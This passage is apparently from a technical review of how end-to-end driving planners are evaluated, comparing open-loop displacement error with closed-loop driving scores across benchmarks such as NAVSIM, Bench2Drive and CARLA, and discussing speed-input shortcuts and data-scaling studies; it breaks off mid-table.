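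*Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on drones, credits de Haan and colleagues (2019) with showing that extra information can make an imitation policy worse in this way. Codevilla and colleagues (2019) described the inertia problem in policies that receive their own speed. Suppose a car waits 30 seconds at a red light while a camera records 20 frames a second. The driver stays stopped in 599 of the 600 frames. A model that has learned to stay stopped whenever its speed is zero makes one mistake on the recording, but in closed loop that mistake can leave it standing at the light indefinitely.

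Removing the copied input doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The drone policy in *Aero-VPA* copied the last speed command it had sent. Without that command as an input, it relied on the measured speed instead. This weakens the case that early access to ego status is the sole cause, because training on the recordings still rewards any way of reaching the same prediction.

### A false reading and a faster car

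Altering the speed reading shows how strongly the plan depends on it, but does not reproduce a change of speed. If the tester changes the reading from 10 to 15 m/s, the images still change from frame to frame as they did at 10 m/s. In a car actually travelling at 15 m/s, the reading and the images agree.

When the speed reading in a recording is altered, the tester still scores the plan against the path the car took at its true speed, so a planner that relies on the reading scores worse. If the car really were going faster, the reading would be accurate and a longer path would be correct. Ignoring the speed reading would make a planner immune to the alteration, but it could make the planner worse at driving at a new speed.

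Halving the speed reading or raising it by half also produces mostly familiar speeds, since the average in nuScenes is only 5.1 m/s. The unfamiliar part is that the speed does not match the images, which a broken speed sensor could cause but driving faster would not.

A planner that receives several frames could in principle detect a contradiction between them and a false speed reading. Winter and colleagues gave six vision-language models false speeds in their text prompts and asked them to classify the car's current speed as stopped, slow or moderate. The median score was 11%, far below the 33.3% expected from guessing, because the models' answers generally matched the false statement. Yet in three of the models, a linear readout of the internal activations estimated the true speed from video to within 4.7 to 5.8 km/h on average, so these models had information that could have exposed the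 false speed but did not use it. None of the six were driving policies trained by imitation, so the result is only suggestive for planners.

Changing the scene while keeping the speed reading true avoids the contradiction. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) did this in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* with Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that writes out its reasoning before planning a path. In a simulator built from real recordings, they made a car ahead either stop or keep driving. In 24 scenes where only braking could prevent a collision, Alpamayo slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the stopped car in 13. It never hit the car when the car kept driving.

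In separate simulated scenes, a readout of the network's visual features predicted almost perfectly whether an obstacle was present, so an inability to detect obstacles does not explain the failure. On 273 recorded scenes with a stationary object ahead, the length of Alpamayo's plan correlated with the vehicle's own speed (0.645) but not with the distance to the object (0.009). This is weaker evidence because most of the objects were cars parked at the kerb and none required braking.

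Cercola and colleagues also removed one input at a time. Removing the car's motion history shifted the plan forwards or backwards about ten times as far as blanking the cameras did, though the cameras mattered much more for sideways movement. The factor of ten somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because a plan made without speed information can easily be tens of metres too long or short.

Their results for VaVAM, a planner with no speed reading, show that a model can infer speed from images alone. When the researchers replaced the moving sequence with a single repeated frame, VaVAM's plans became too short to reach the obstacle. *Instructions Before Actions*, another 2026 paper, describes a test that repeats one frame and also sets the motion history to stationary. This keeps the inputs consistent, as they would be in a parked car, but the tester can't tell which one changed the plan.

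A tester could imitate faster driving more closely by skipping every second frame, as Roosild did, and doubling the speed reading to match. The recorded path would still be a poor standard in bends, because a driver might not have taken them at twice the speed.

### Displacement error depends on speed

Tests on genuine recordings at a new speed avoid these contradictions but raise a problem of measurement. A plan covers a fixed time, so a faster car's plan is longer and has more room for error. If a planner overestimates the car's speed by 5%, the last point of a three-second plan is

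$$0.05 \times v \times 3$$

metres too far ahead. That is 0.75 m at 5 m/s and 4.5 m at 30 m/s.

Not every mistake grows at this rate. The table gives the final displacement error after three seconds for three mistakes.

| Mistake in the plan | At 5 m/s | At 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Speed 5% too high | 0.75 m | 4.5 m |
| Path curvature wrong by 0.001 per metre | 0.11 m | 4.05 m |
| Acceleration wrong by 0.5 m/s² | 2.25 m | 2.25 m |

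A rise in displacement error at higher speeds therefore does not prove that a planner is failing at those speeds. An error that stays constant as speed falls can also hide a real decline in performance. If a planner's speed error doubles from 5% to 10% as the car slows from 20 to 10 m/s, its final displacement error is 3 m at both speeds.

The PAVE dataset contains more than 140 hours of real driving in production cars, about 100 of them with the cars' driver-assistance systems in control. Li, Wang and colleagues trained a model to predict the next five seconds of driving from camera images, the car's past motion and a label for the intended direction. The model's average displacement error (ADE) was 1.27 m in urban areas and 1.76 m on highways. Its final displacement error (FDE) was 4.59 m in urban areas and 11.38 m on highways.

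The researchers attribute the larger highway errors to higher speed. FDE was 2.5 times as large on highways, so if the cars drove more than 2.5 times as fast there, the error per metre travelled was smaller. The paper does not give separate average speeds for the two areas.

Speed may not be the whole explanation, though. A constant speed error makes the FDE about twice the ADE, and a constant acceleration error makes it about three times the ADE. On highways the FDE was 6.5 times the ADE, so much of the error arose near the end of the plan. The type of driver may also have contributed. The FDE was 10.40 m when the assistance systems drove and 4.76 m when humans did, but the paper does not separate the effect of driver type from that of road type (highway or urban).

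A fairer comparison would first split the error into a part along the road and a part across it. Dividing the part along the road by the car's speed gives how many seconds early or late the plan is. A 5% speed error over three seconds is then 0.15 s at any speed. Metres are still the better unit where the car has to stop, because overshooting a stop line by 2 m is the same fault at any approach speed.

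Sideways error should also stay in metres, because lanes don't widen in proportion to speed. Testers should measure it at the same distance along the road rather than after the same time. In three seconds, a car covers 15 m at 5 m/s and 90 m at 30 m/s, so the faster plan may include a whole bend that the slower one doesn't reach.

Even with these measures, testers need a second model trained at the new speed to tell whether errors come from a gap in the training data or from the greater difficulty of fast driving. Roosild's experiment allows this comparison for steering. On the fast recordings, the single-frame model trained on slow driving had about twice the error of the one trained on fast driving. Both models received the same images and had to match the same steering, so the difficulty of the recordings cannot explain the difference.

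## Comparing models: which open-loop scores predict driving

On nuScenes, a network that received only the car's motion matched the best camera-based planners on displacement error. Results like this raise doubts about how far developers can trust open-loop scores when they compare models. To find out, researchers score a set of models both on recordings and in closed-loop driving, then measure how well the two sets of scores agree.

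A common measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation. The researchers rank the $n$ models by each score and take the difference $d_i$ between the two ranks of each model. If no models tie, the correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

A rank correlation is 1 if both scores put the models in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and near 0 if they are unrelated. Some studies use Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves and is 1 when one score rises in a straight line with the other. Error should fall as driving improves, so a good error measure has a correlation near −1 with the driving score, though papers often leave out the minus sign.

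### Steering error in simulated towns

In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) used CARLA to train steering networks that had 4, 8 or 12 convolutional layers and differed in their training data and methods. The networks learned to imitate an expert program that knew the exact position of every road user. The team recorded 80 hours of the program's driving and disturbed its steering in a tenth of the data so that the recordings included some recoveries.

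In the closed-loop test, each network attempted 25 trips through traffic, both in the training town and in an unfamiliar town with unfamiliar weather. The researchers recorded completed trips, distance covered towards the goal, and kilometres driven between infractions. They compared these results with steering error on held-out recordings.

The agreement between open-loop error and driving quality was weak. Two networks with the same error could differ greatly in how well they drove, and a network with a very low error could drive catastrophically. Agreement was especially poor when the researchers measured error with one forward-facing camera on the expert's ordinary driving, which was how most developers tested their models at the time.

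Error on images from cameras facing 30 degrees to the left and right predicted driving better. A side camera records roughly what the front camera would if the car had turned away from its lane, so error on its images partly measures whether the network would steer back.

Codevilla and colleagues also compared six ways of scoring the same steering errors. In the table, $a_i$ is the expert's steering in frame $i$, $\hat a_i$ is the network's, and $v_i$ is the car's speed.

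| Measure | Value that the tester averages over all frames |
|---|---|
| Squared error | $(a_i-\hat a_i)^2$ |
| Absolute error | $\lvert a_i-\hat a_i\rvert$ |
| Speed-weighted error | $\lvert a_i-\hat a_i\rvert\, v_i$ |
| Cumulative speed-weighted error | $\lvert \sum_{t=0}^{T}(a_{i+t}-\hat a_{i+t})\,v_{i+t}\rvert$ |
| Quantized classification error | 1 if only one of the two counts as "left", "straight" or "right", otherwise 0 |
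| Thresholded relative error | 1 if the error is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's steering, otherwise 0 |

The cumulative measure distinguishes a constant error from an alternating one. If a network steers 0.02 too far left for ten frames at 10 m/s, the sum is 2, whereas errors of the same size that alternate between left and right sum to 0. The last two measures ignore the size of an error once it crosses a threshold. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the allowed error is 0.03 when the expert steers 0.30 in a bend, but only 0.002 when the expert steers 0.02 on a nearly straight road.

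The researchers' proposed measures correlated with driving over 60% better than squared error did. The correlation could still be modest, since a rise from 0.3 to 0.5 would be an improvement of that size.

The networks controlled only the steering, while the expert program controlled the speed through throttle and brake. The study therefore can't show whether any of the measures would predict how a model drives at an unfamiliar speed.

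Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar (2025), in *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving*, repeated the comparison on 36 harder CARLA routes averaging 1.5 km. Using the Driving Score and other closed-loop measures, they found even weaker agreement than earlier studies had. The correlation with the Driving Score was 0.56 for the thresholded relative error and 0.22 for the quantized classification error. Both correlations were lower than that of the final displacement error (FDE).

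The low value of 0.22 may partly reflect the threshold. Aich and colleagues set it at 0.5 on CARLA's steering scale of −1 to 1, so a model that steered 0.4 on a straight road would still count as going straight. They also note that weighting errors by speed had not improved agreement with success rate in the earlier study. A likely reason is that the expert drove at a constant 35 km/h on straights and slowed down for turns, so the weighting gave less importance to errors in turns.

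The alternative that Aich and colleagues propose gives more weight to errors in frames where the model is uncertain. They run the model several times on the same input, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and take the variance of the outputs as the uncertainty $u_i$. The score is

$$\text{UWE} = \sum_{t} \beta_t\; \mathbb{E}\big[u_i^{\gamma}\, \mathcal{L}_t(a_i, \hat a_i)\big]$$

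where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over frames, $\mathcal{L}_t$ is an ordinary error such as the absolute error, $\gamma$ sets how much uncertainty matters, and the $\beta_t$ weight the different errors. This score had a correlation of 0.69 with the Driving Score. The researchers optimized the $\beta_t$, and a score tuned on one set of models may do less well on another. They report a larger improvement on a small remote-controlled car driven on real pavements.

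Open-loop scores can correlate much better with driving performance when only one part of the system varies. *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a test of 16 object detectors in the same driving program. All the open-loop detection scores correlated highly with driving performance. Each detector's mistakes passed through the same planner and controller, whereas complete driving models can also differ in how they respond to their own errors.

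### Displacement error and the order of planners

The nuPlan benchmark tests planned paths in both open loop and closed loop, which made it easier to compare the two. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues (2023) found no meaningful correlation between displacement error and closed-loop driving. Wang and colleagues report that the top open-loop method in nuPlan's 2023 competition performed poorly in closed loop.

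Wang and colleagues looked for the same pattern in seven planners with published Bench2Drive results. The Driving Scores below come from the protocol that penalizes slow driving. In both rankings, a rank of 1 means the lowest value.

| Planner | L2 error | Driving Score | Rank by error | Rank by Driving Score | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 0.73 | 37.72 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Hydra-MDP | 0.82 | 52.80 | 2 | 6 | 16 |
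| VAD | 0.91 | 39.42 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 0.92 | 65.89 | 4 | 7 | 9 |
| ThinkTwice | 0.95 | 39.88 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| DriveAdapter | 1.01 | 42.91 | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| TCP | 1.70 | 23.63 | 7 | 1 | 36 |

UniAD has the smallest error and the second-lowest Driving Score. Wang and colleagues give the rank correlation as −0.36, but their own figures don't produce this value. The squared differences add up to 64, so

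$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \times 64}{7 \times 48} = -0.14$$

The correction strengthens their conclusion that the error is a poor predictor of driving performance. TCP accounts for more than half of the total. Without TCP, the correlation is +0.37, which would mean that planners with larger errors tend to drive better. Seven planners are too few to establish even the direction of the relationship.

### How NAVSIM scores a plan

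To compute the PDM Score (PDMS), NAVSIM's software moves the car along its four-second plan while other road users follow their recorded paths. It then combines five sub-scores:

$$\text{PDMS} = \text{NC} \times \text{DAC} \times \frac{5\,\text{TTC} + 2\,\text{C} + 5\,\text{EP}}{12}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| NC (no at-fault collision) | 1 if the plan causes no collision, 0 if it causes one |
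| DAC (drivable area compliance) | 1 if the car stays on the drivable surface, otherwise 0 |
| TTC (time to collision) | 1 if the car always keeps a sufficient time margin to a collision, otherwise 0 |
| C (comfort) | 1 if acceleration and changes of acceleration stay within set limits, otherwise 0 |
| EP (ego progress) | Progress along the route, from 0 to 1, relative to an estimate of what is safely possible |

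Some violations can also receive an intermediate value. The benchmark score is the average over all scenes, usually multiplied by 100.

Suppose a planner approaches slower traffic. Its plan stays on the road, hits nothing, keeps its distance, brakes gently and makes 80% of the possible progress. The score is

$$1 \times 1 \times \frac{5 + 2 + 5 \times 0.8}{12} = 0.917$$

If the same plan came too close to the car ahead, TTC would be 0 and the score would drop to 0.5. If it hit that car, NC and the score would both be 0. A plan to stand still, with no progress and no other fault, would score 0.583.

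The second version of NAVSIM uses an extended score, EPDMS. Driving in the wrong direction or through a red light also sets the score to zero, and the weighted average includes lane keeping and a second comfort check. The planner is not penalized for breaking a rule that the human driver also broke in the same scene.

This version also introduced pseudo-simulation, a method by Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025). A recorded scene always puts the car where the human driver had put it. Pseudo-simulation adds a second stage, in which the planner makes a new plan from camera views rendered around the position the human reached four seconds later. The score therefore includes some situations slightly off the recorded path. The views are rendered in advance, so testers don't need to run a camera simulator alongside the planner.

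Errors that build up over several plans can still go undetected. Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LaWanle*, a benchmark for turning at junctions, that the planner never receives a view that its own plan produced. A planner that steers slightly too little every time would eventually leave the area that the rendered views cover, but the test ends before that happens.

### Eight planners on two benchmarks

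Wang and colleagues collected published results for 15 planners to test whether the PDM Score predicts driving better than displacement error does. Eight of the planners had both a PDM Score and a Bench2Drive Driving Score.

| Planner | NC | DAC | TTC | EP | PDM Score | Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 97.8 | 91.9 | 92.9 | 78.8 | 83.4 | 45.81 |
| Hydra-MDP | 98.3 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 59.95 |
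| WoTE | 98.5 | 96.8 | 94.9 | 81.9 | 88.3 | 61.71 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 98.1 | 97.7 | 94.6 | 81.8 | 88.6 | 73.86 |
| VADv2 | 98.3 | 97.4 | 95.7 | 82.3 | 89.3 | 76.15 |
| SafeDrive | 99.5 | 99.0 | 97.2 | 84.3 | 91.6 | 66.77 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 98.5 | 98.4 | 95.0 | 88.6 | 92.0 | 89.15 |
| DriveSuprim | 98.6 | 98.6 | 95.5 | 91.3 | 93.5 | 83.02 |

The rank correlation with the Driving Score was 0.90 for the PDM Score, 0.83 for progress alone, 0.71 for staying on the road, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. All eight planners scored at least 99.9 for comfort, so that sub-score couldn't distinguish them.

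The PDM Score ordered 25 of the 28 possible model pairs correctly. Two of the three errors involved SafeDrive, which has a higher PDM Score than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 but drove worse than both on Bench2Drive. Wang and colleagues attribute this to SafeDrive's caution. It checks its plans closely for collisions and road departures, which raises its safety sub-scores on NAVSIM, but in closed loop it would lose points for driving too slowly and running out of time.

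This explanation does not fit their data well. SafeDrive made more progress on NAVSIM than either of the planners that overtook it. Wang and colleagues also say that these Driving Scores come from Bench2Drive's standard protocol, which does not penalize slow driving and has a relaxed time limit.

The difference might come from the protocols instead. The SafeDrive paper lists the slow-driving penalty among its scoring rules. If SafeDrive's score of 66.77 includes that penalty, it should be compared with Hydra-NeXt's score under the stricter protocol, which is slightly lower at 65.89. Testing both planners under one protocol would settle this.

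No formula that rises with all four sub-scores (NC, DAC, TTC and EP) can correct the ranking errors, because in each of the three misordered pairs, the planner that drove worse scored higher on all four. The sub-scores did not measure whatever made these planners drive worse. Wang and colleagues tried a shorter formula, NC × DAC × EP, and obtained the same correlation of 0.90.

They suggest that small errors grow during a drive. A plan that makes 2% less progress loses less than one point on NAVSIM. In closed loop, the same slowness could make the car miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time. This seems more plausible on long routes than on Bench2Drive's, which are only about 150 m long. Another possible cause is that Bench2Drive's traffic reacts to the planner's driving. If a planner cuts in close to another car on NAVSIM, that car continues on its recorded path, but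 on Bench2Drive it may brake or swerve into a new conflict.

With only eight planners, the correlations are imprecise. Rough 95% intervals from Fisher's transformation are 0.55 to 0.98 for the PDM Score, 0.31 to 0.97 for progress and −0.38 to 0.88 for collisions. The data therefore do not establish that progress predicts driving better than collisions do. Leaving out SafeDrive raises the correlation for collisions from 0.45 to 0.67.

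The high correlation also depends on including weaker planners. It falls to 0.60 among the five planners with the highest PDM Scores. UniAD, Hydra-MDP and WoTE are the bottom three in both rankings. A score can separate them from the leaders without helping much to choose among the leaders.

The results come from separate papers, and the planners differ in their image networks, sensors and training data. Bench2Drive also supplies its own simulated training set, so the network tested there is probably not the one tested on NAVSIM's real images. If so, the correlation is across designs, each trained twice, and is weaker evidence about any particular trained network.

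Closed-loop scores also vary between runs. Wang and colleagues estimate that one model's Driving Score changes by about 5 points, and most published scores come from a single run. Hydra-MDP and WoTE are less than 2 points apart, and Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 are slightly more than 2 apart, so repeating the runs could reverse the order of either pair.

### An ordinary turn

Gao and colleagues tested whether planners with high NAVSIM scores can turn left or right at a junction. They collected 269 turns of about 90 degrees from three closed-loop simulators, AlpaSim, Odyssey and HUGSIM, which rebuild scenes from recordings of real drives. They counted a turn as a failure if the car left the road, caused a collision, did not take the turn, stalled or never reached the junction, but not if it only crossed a lane marking or ran a red light.

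The table gives the percentage of turns passed. The last model is the researchers' own, based on the lane-keeping network of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The human results come from replaying the recorded drives.

| Model | PDM Score | EPDMS | AlpaSim | Odyssey | HUGSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 90.1 | 13.2 | 37.8 | 54.3 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 91.7 | 8.9 | 33.3 | 68.1 |
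| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 89.2 | 18.6 | 12.9 | 41.9 |
| garage | 88.6 | 88.6 | 54.2 | 40.6 | 51.3 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | – | – | 66.0 | 28.2 | 41.9 |
| UniAD | – | – | 4.3 | 9.2 | 57.1 |
| openpilot, further trained | 88.5 | 88.7 | 75.9 | 56.4 | 46.6 |
| Recorded human drive | 94.6 | 94.5 | 100 | 89.4 | 88.0 |

The six released models passed 36% of the turns on average. Collisions with other vehicles accounted for only about a tenth of the failures. On Odyssey, four of the models passed between 33% and 56% of the turns, but completed 87% to 91% of straight stretches of similar length.

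For the five models with a NAVSIM score, the rank correlation between PDM Score and turns passed is −0.90 on AlpaSim, −0.60 on Odyssey and +0.60 on HUGSIM. The extended score, which includes the pseudo-simulation stage, gives the same three values. The negative correlations do not show that a high NAVSIM score makes a model worse at turning, because with five models a correlation of 0.90 or more in either direction occurs by chance about one time in twelve. The two models that did best on AlpaSim were also developed on it, and models generally did better on the simulator that their developers had used.

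NAVSIM includes 2,406 scenes in which the human driver turned by at least 30 degrees within four seconds. The plans of the four released models with a score succeeded in 86% to 95% of these scenes. Gao and colleagues used a stricter rule for success here than in closed loop, so the difference in difficulty must come from the test itself.

About half of these scenes begin when the car is already turning, so the planner only has to continue the turn. When the turn has not yet begun, a plan to drive straight rarely leaves the road within four seconds. In one example where the human driver turned right by 50 degrees, a plan that turned scored 0.98 and a plan that went straight scored 0.95.

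Every NAVSIM scene also starts from a position on or near the human's path. Gao and colleagues measured how much this matters for garage. Its planned position two seconds ahead lay outside a one-metre-wide corridor around the human path in 2% to 3% of frames when it planned from recorded positions inside a junction, and in 12% when it had driven itself into the junction.

Small errors can decide whether a model passes a turn. The researchers started each HUGSIM turn from eight slightly different positions, headings or speeds. Most models had mixed results on between 23% and 41% of the turns, passing from some starts and failing from others. The passing and failing cars kept similar headings until the junction, where the failing car's heading began to drift.

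To confirm that heading mattered, the researchers turned the car by 4 degrees at the entrance to junctions that three models had passed. Garage then failed 3 of 17 turns, the openpilot model 5 of 27 and WA-JEPA 14 of 44. The side on which they failed depended on the model. Moving the car sideways by 5 cm caused one failure in 176 runs. In another experiment, rotating the models' plans to correct the heading error rescued 36 of 71 failed turns, while rotating them by the same amount in a random direction rescued 3.

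Starting 1 m/s too fast or too slow made little difference by the junction, because the models had corrected their speed on the way. These starts therefore do not test turning at an unfamiliar speed, and Gao and colleagues leave open whether entry speed explains some of the failures.

A total closed-loop score can also hide poor turning. On HUGSIM, garage and WA-JEPA both score 0.46, but WA-JEPA passes 68% of the turns and garage 51%. The score depends mostly on how a model reacts to vehicles that the benchmark adds to the scene, some of which are programmed to steer into the car.

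### Choosing between two versions of one model

Developers usually choose between successive versions of one model, and rarely between separate models such as UniAD and DriveSuprim. Differences in sensors, image networks and training data help to produce a correlation across models, but two versions of one model may not differ in any of these. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation between versions could be higher or lower than 0.90. They cite work by Waymo in which open-loop error and closed-loop failures both fell within one model family as data and computing power grew.

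Checkpoints from one training run share the same design and data and differ only in how long they have trained. For *On the Choice of Data for Efficient Training and Validation*, Klingner, Müller and colleagues (2022) trained a planner called TransFuser four times in CARLA. They saved a checkpoint every five epochs (passes through the training data) and tested each one on ten long routes in an unfamiliar town. The Driving Score varied between about 5 and 35 within a run and did not settle towards the end.

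The researchers then asked which checkpoint a developer would have picked without access to the test town. One selection rule in the table uses validation loss, an open-loop error on held-out recordings. The others use the Driving Score on separate validation routes. Tiny routes cover one junction or turn, short routes are 300 to 500 m long, and long routes exceed 1 km. The figures in the table are Driving Scores in the test town.

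| Rule for choosing the checkpoint | 100,000 images | 160,000 images, run 1 | 160,000 images, run 2 | 220,000 images | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last checkpoint | 8.9 | 26.3 | 17.5 | 15.8 | 17.1 |
| Lowest validation loss | 13.8 | 16.9 | 19.8 | 19.6 | 17.5 |
| Best on 160 tiny routes | 13.4 | 32.7 | 13.7 | 26.3 | 21.5 |
| Best on 22 short routes | 12.6 | 26.3 | 26.5 | 26.7 | 23.0 |
| Best on 12 long routes | 22.3 | 26.3 | 28.9 | 30.8 | 27.1 |
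| Best on 6 long routes | 12.6 | 17.7 | 16.1 | 15.8 | 15.6 |

Choosing a checkpoint by open-loop error was hardly better on average than taking the last one. Closed-loop validation helped, but only with enough routes. With six long routes, a single event such as a blocked car could change the score so much that the choice was worse than with no validation. Twelve long routes gave the best average but took about five hours per checkpoint. Klingner and colleagues recommend a medium-sized set of short routes as a compromise, since eleven short routes took half as long and gave an average of 22.9.

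A change to a model can affect its driving while barely changing its NAVSIM score. The garage model's developers also released a version from an earlier training stage, which does not receive the route. Gao and colleagues found that the two versions differed by less than 0.5 points on EPDMS. In closed loop, the pass rate on turns was lower for the version without the route, by 7 percentage points on AlpaSim, 19 on Odyssey and 29 on HUGSIM. Conversely, the openpilot model's EPDMS fell by 0.35 points after further training, with no clear change in its closed-loop scores.

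A change in how a model handles unfamiliar speeds would be just as hard to detect on NAVSIM, where every recorded scene starts at the human driver's speed. To detect it, the developer has to run both versions of the model in closed loop at the new speed.

Comparing two versions of a model takes several runs of each. When Klingner and colleagues tested the same checkpoint three times, its Driving Score had a standard deviation of 2.6 to 4.8 points. If the standard deviation is 4 points and the new version is truly 3 points better, the old version would still score higher about 30% of the time with one run each. Averaging nine runs of each would reduce that to about 6%.

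## Open-loop and closed-loop results as data and compute grow

Variation between runs is less of a problem when researchers train one design many times with widely different amounts of data or compute, and measure both open-loop and closed-loop results each time. At least four such studies have appeared since late 2024, and their results conflict on whether closed-loop driving keeps improving as open-loop error falls.

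### Fewer failures with more compute at Waymo

Open-loop and closed-loop results agree most closely in a study from the robotaxi company Waymo. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models of the same design, with 900,000 to 118 million weights, on data from about 447,000 hours of human driving. The models receive a description of the road layout, the traffic lights and the recent movements of road users, but no camera images. They predict how up to eight road users will move over the next 11 seconds.

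The researchers set seven budgets for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations spent on training. The largest budget was more than 100 times the smallest. For each budget $C$, they tried different combinations of model size and data and estimated the lowest loss that the budget could achieve. They then fitted

$$L(C) = a\,C^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $b$ is negative. The first term is a power law, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by the same factor. The constant $L_\infty$ is a floor that more compute does not remove. The same form, with the number of failures in place of the loss, describes their closed-loop results. Suppose a model fails 200 scenarios, the floor is 100 and $b$ is −0.3. A tenfold increase in compute halves the part above the floor, so failures drop to 150, and another tenfold increase brings them to 125.

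For the closed-loop tests, the researchers briefly trained each model further to plan only for the car and to follow a given route. Each simulated scenario lasted 30 seconds, in which some road users repeated their recorded movements and others reacted to the car. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 candidate paths. The software chose among them by favoring paths that were close to the others and adding a bonus for progress along the route. The car then followed the first 0.1 seconds of the chosen path. The researchers adjusted the bonus for each model so that all models were about equally assertive.

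A scenario counted as a failure if the car caused a collision or made significantly more or less progress than the human driver. Failures fell as compute grew, following a curve similar to the open-loop loss curve. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

This scoring makes agreement more likely, because both progress conditions measure how closely the car imitates the recording. A car fails if it waits safely for much longer than the human did, but it can drift over a lane marking and still pass as long as it hits nothing and keeps pace. Counting only collisions and road departures would be a more independent check.

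Baniodeh and colleagues also caution that their range of compute is too small to establish a power law for open-loop displacement error or closed-loop failures. A parabola fitted their displacement errors better. Waymo's public summary, *New Insights for Scaling Laws in Autonomous Driving* (2025), is less careful and states that developers can begin to "know with certainty" that better and larger datasets and models will improve performance. It also extends the result to real-world driving, although all the closed-loop tests were simulations.

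### More data for planners that use cameras

Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Scaling Laws for Imitation Learning-Based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, reached a different conclusion with a planner that uses cameras and lidar. They trained it on datasets ranging from 10,000 to 4 million recorded clips, the largest amounting to about 30,000 hours. On 1,300 test clips, the normalized average displacement error $Y$ depended on the amount of data $X$ as

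$$Y = 0.6833\,X^{-0.188}$$

so doubling the data lowered the error by about 12%. The correlation between the logarithms of $X$ and $Y$ was −0.963.

Zheng and colleagues rebuilt 100 scenes from recordings for the closed-loop test and scored the planner on safety, efficiency, rule-following, comfort and navigation. Navigation and efficiency improved steadily with more data, while rule-following improved unevenly. Safety and comfort rose quickly at first, then more slowly between 200,000 and 700,000 clips. They conclude that closed-loop performance does not follow a power law, and suggest that once a planner is fairly accurate, small errors in its path rarely affect safety.

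The conclusions in the paper's first version, posted in December 2024 under a different title, seem to have been more optimistic. Baniodeh and colleagues cite that version as demonstrating a power law with both open-loop and closed-loop tests.

The later conclusion goes further than the evidence, because Zheng and colleagues plotted displacement error on a logarithmic scale and the closed-loop scores on a linear one. A score with a maximum has to level off; if a safety score starts at 60 out of 100 and its 40-point shortfall shrinks with the same exponent of −0.188, three tenfold increases in data add about 14, 9 and 6 points. Fitting the shortfall instead of the score would have made the comparison fairer. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not match the open-loop and closed-loop test conditions.

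Their experiment on rare scenarios suggests that the choice of data can matter more than the amount. They kept the total at 2 million clips but included more clips of one of two scenario types that the model handled poorly. For joining a main road from a side road, raising the number of clips from 643 to 2,569 lowered the displacement error from 0.786 to 0.593, or 25% (the paper gives 22.8%). For a type of lane change, raising the number from 4,972 to 21,836 lowered the error by 33%. According to the formula, reducing overall error by 23% would require four times as much data, or 6 million more clips. However, they tested these gains only in open loop.

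Naumann, Gu and colleagues at NVIDIA found a clearer plateau in *Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025). They trained a camera-based planner on 16 to 8,192 hours of driving and tested it in a simulator on two highway scenarios with little traffic. The average distance the car drove before leaving the road levelled off at about 1 km once the training data reached 256 hours. The plateau remained with a larger image network, a larger planning network, or training images altered to resemble the simulator's.

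Open-loop error continued to fall after 256 hours, but more slowly. On the fitted curve, final displacement error fell by 30% between 16 and 256 hours and by only 16% between 256 and 8,192 hours. Better speed prediction could have lowered this error without helping in the simulated highway test. The planner received the car's speed and acceleration, which help mostly with predicting how far the car will travel, whereas the highway test depended on keeping the car on the road.

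### A high correlation despite a plateau

In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a behaviour-cloned policy on between 100 and 80,000 recorded scenes. Like Waymo's models, it receives a description of the road and other vehicles instead of images. The table gives its closed-loop results on scenes held out of training, averaged over three training runs.

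| Training scenes | Left the road | Hit a vehicle | Reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35.2% | 18.3% | 30.2% |
| 500 | 15.6% | 11.1% | 52.1% |
| 1,000 | 11.4% | 10.7% | 54.3% |
| 5,000 | 8.6% | 7.3% | 57.3% |
| 10,000 | 6.7% | 7.3% | 61.5% |
| 20,000 | 7.7% | 6.0% | 70.9% |
| 40,000 | 6.9% | 7.1% | 56.6% |
| 80,000 | 6.5% | 7.3% | 58.7% |

Jeon and colleagues fitted power laws to these closed-loop results and to the policy's open-loop losses. They report high correlations in most cases and conclude that scaling laws hold in closed loop. But in the table, road departures and collisions show almost no improvement after 10,000 scenes.

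Error rates can correlate strongly with dataset size even if they plateau. The logarithms of the number of scenes and the road-departure rates in the table have a correlation of −0.93, mostly because of the large early improvement. The correlation of −0.963 that Zheng and colleagues found for displacement error is therefore also weak evidence for a power law. Testing whether displacement error still falls over the largest datasets would be more informative.

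Jeon and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict other vehicles' future positions from the policy's internal activations. With more training data, the activations carried less information about distant vehicles, which rarely matter. But the information about nearby vehicles became concentrated in the last second before a collision. A car at 15 m/s travels 15 m in that second, which is usually too short a distance to stop in. This may be one reason more data stopped reducing collisions.

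### Why the studies disagree

Baniodeh and colleagues attribute earlier disagreements between open-loop and closed-loop results to comparisons of models that differed in design, size and training objective. Waymo varied only the scale of one simple design. This is a good explanation for the weak correlations across published planners, but it doesn't explain the results of the other three studies here, which also enlarged one design.

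| Study | What grew | Input | Closed-loop result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baniodeh and colleagues | Network, data and compute together | Description of the scene | Failures kept falling |
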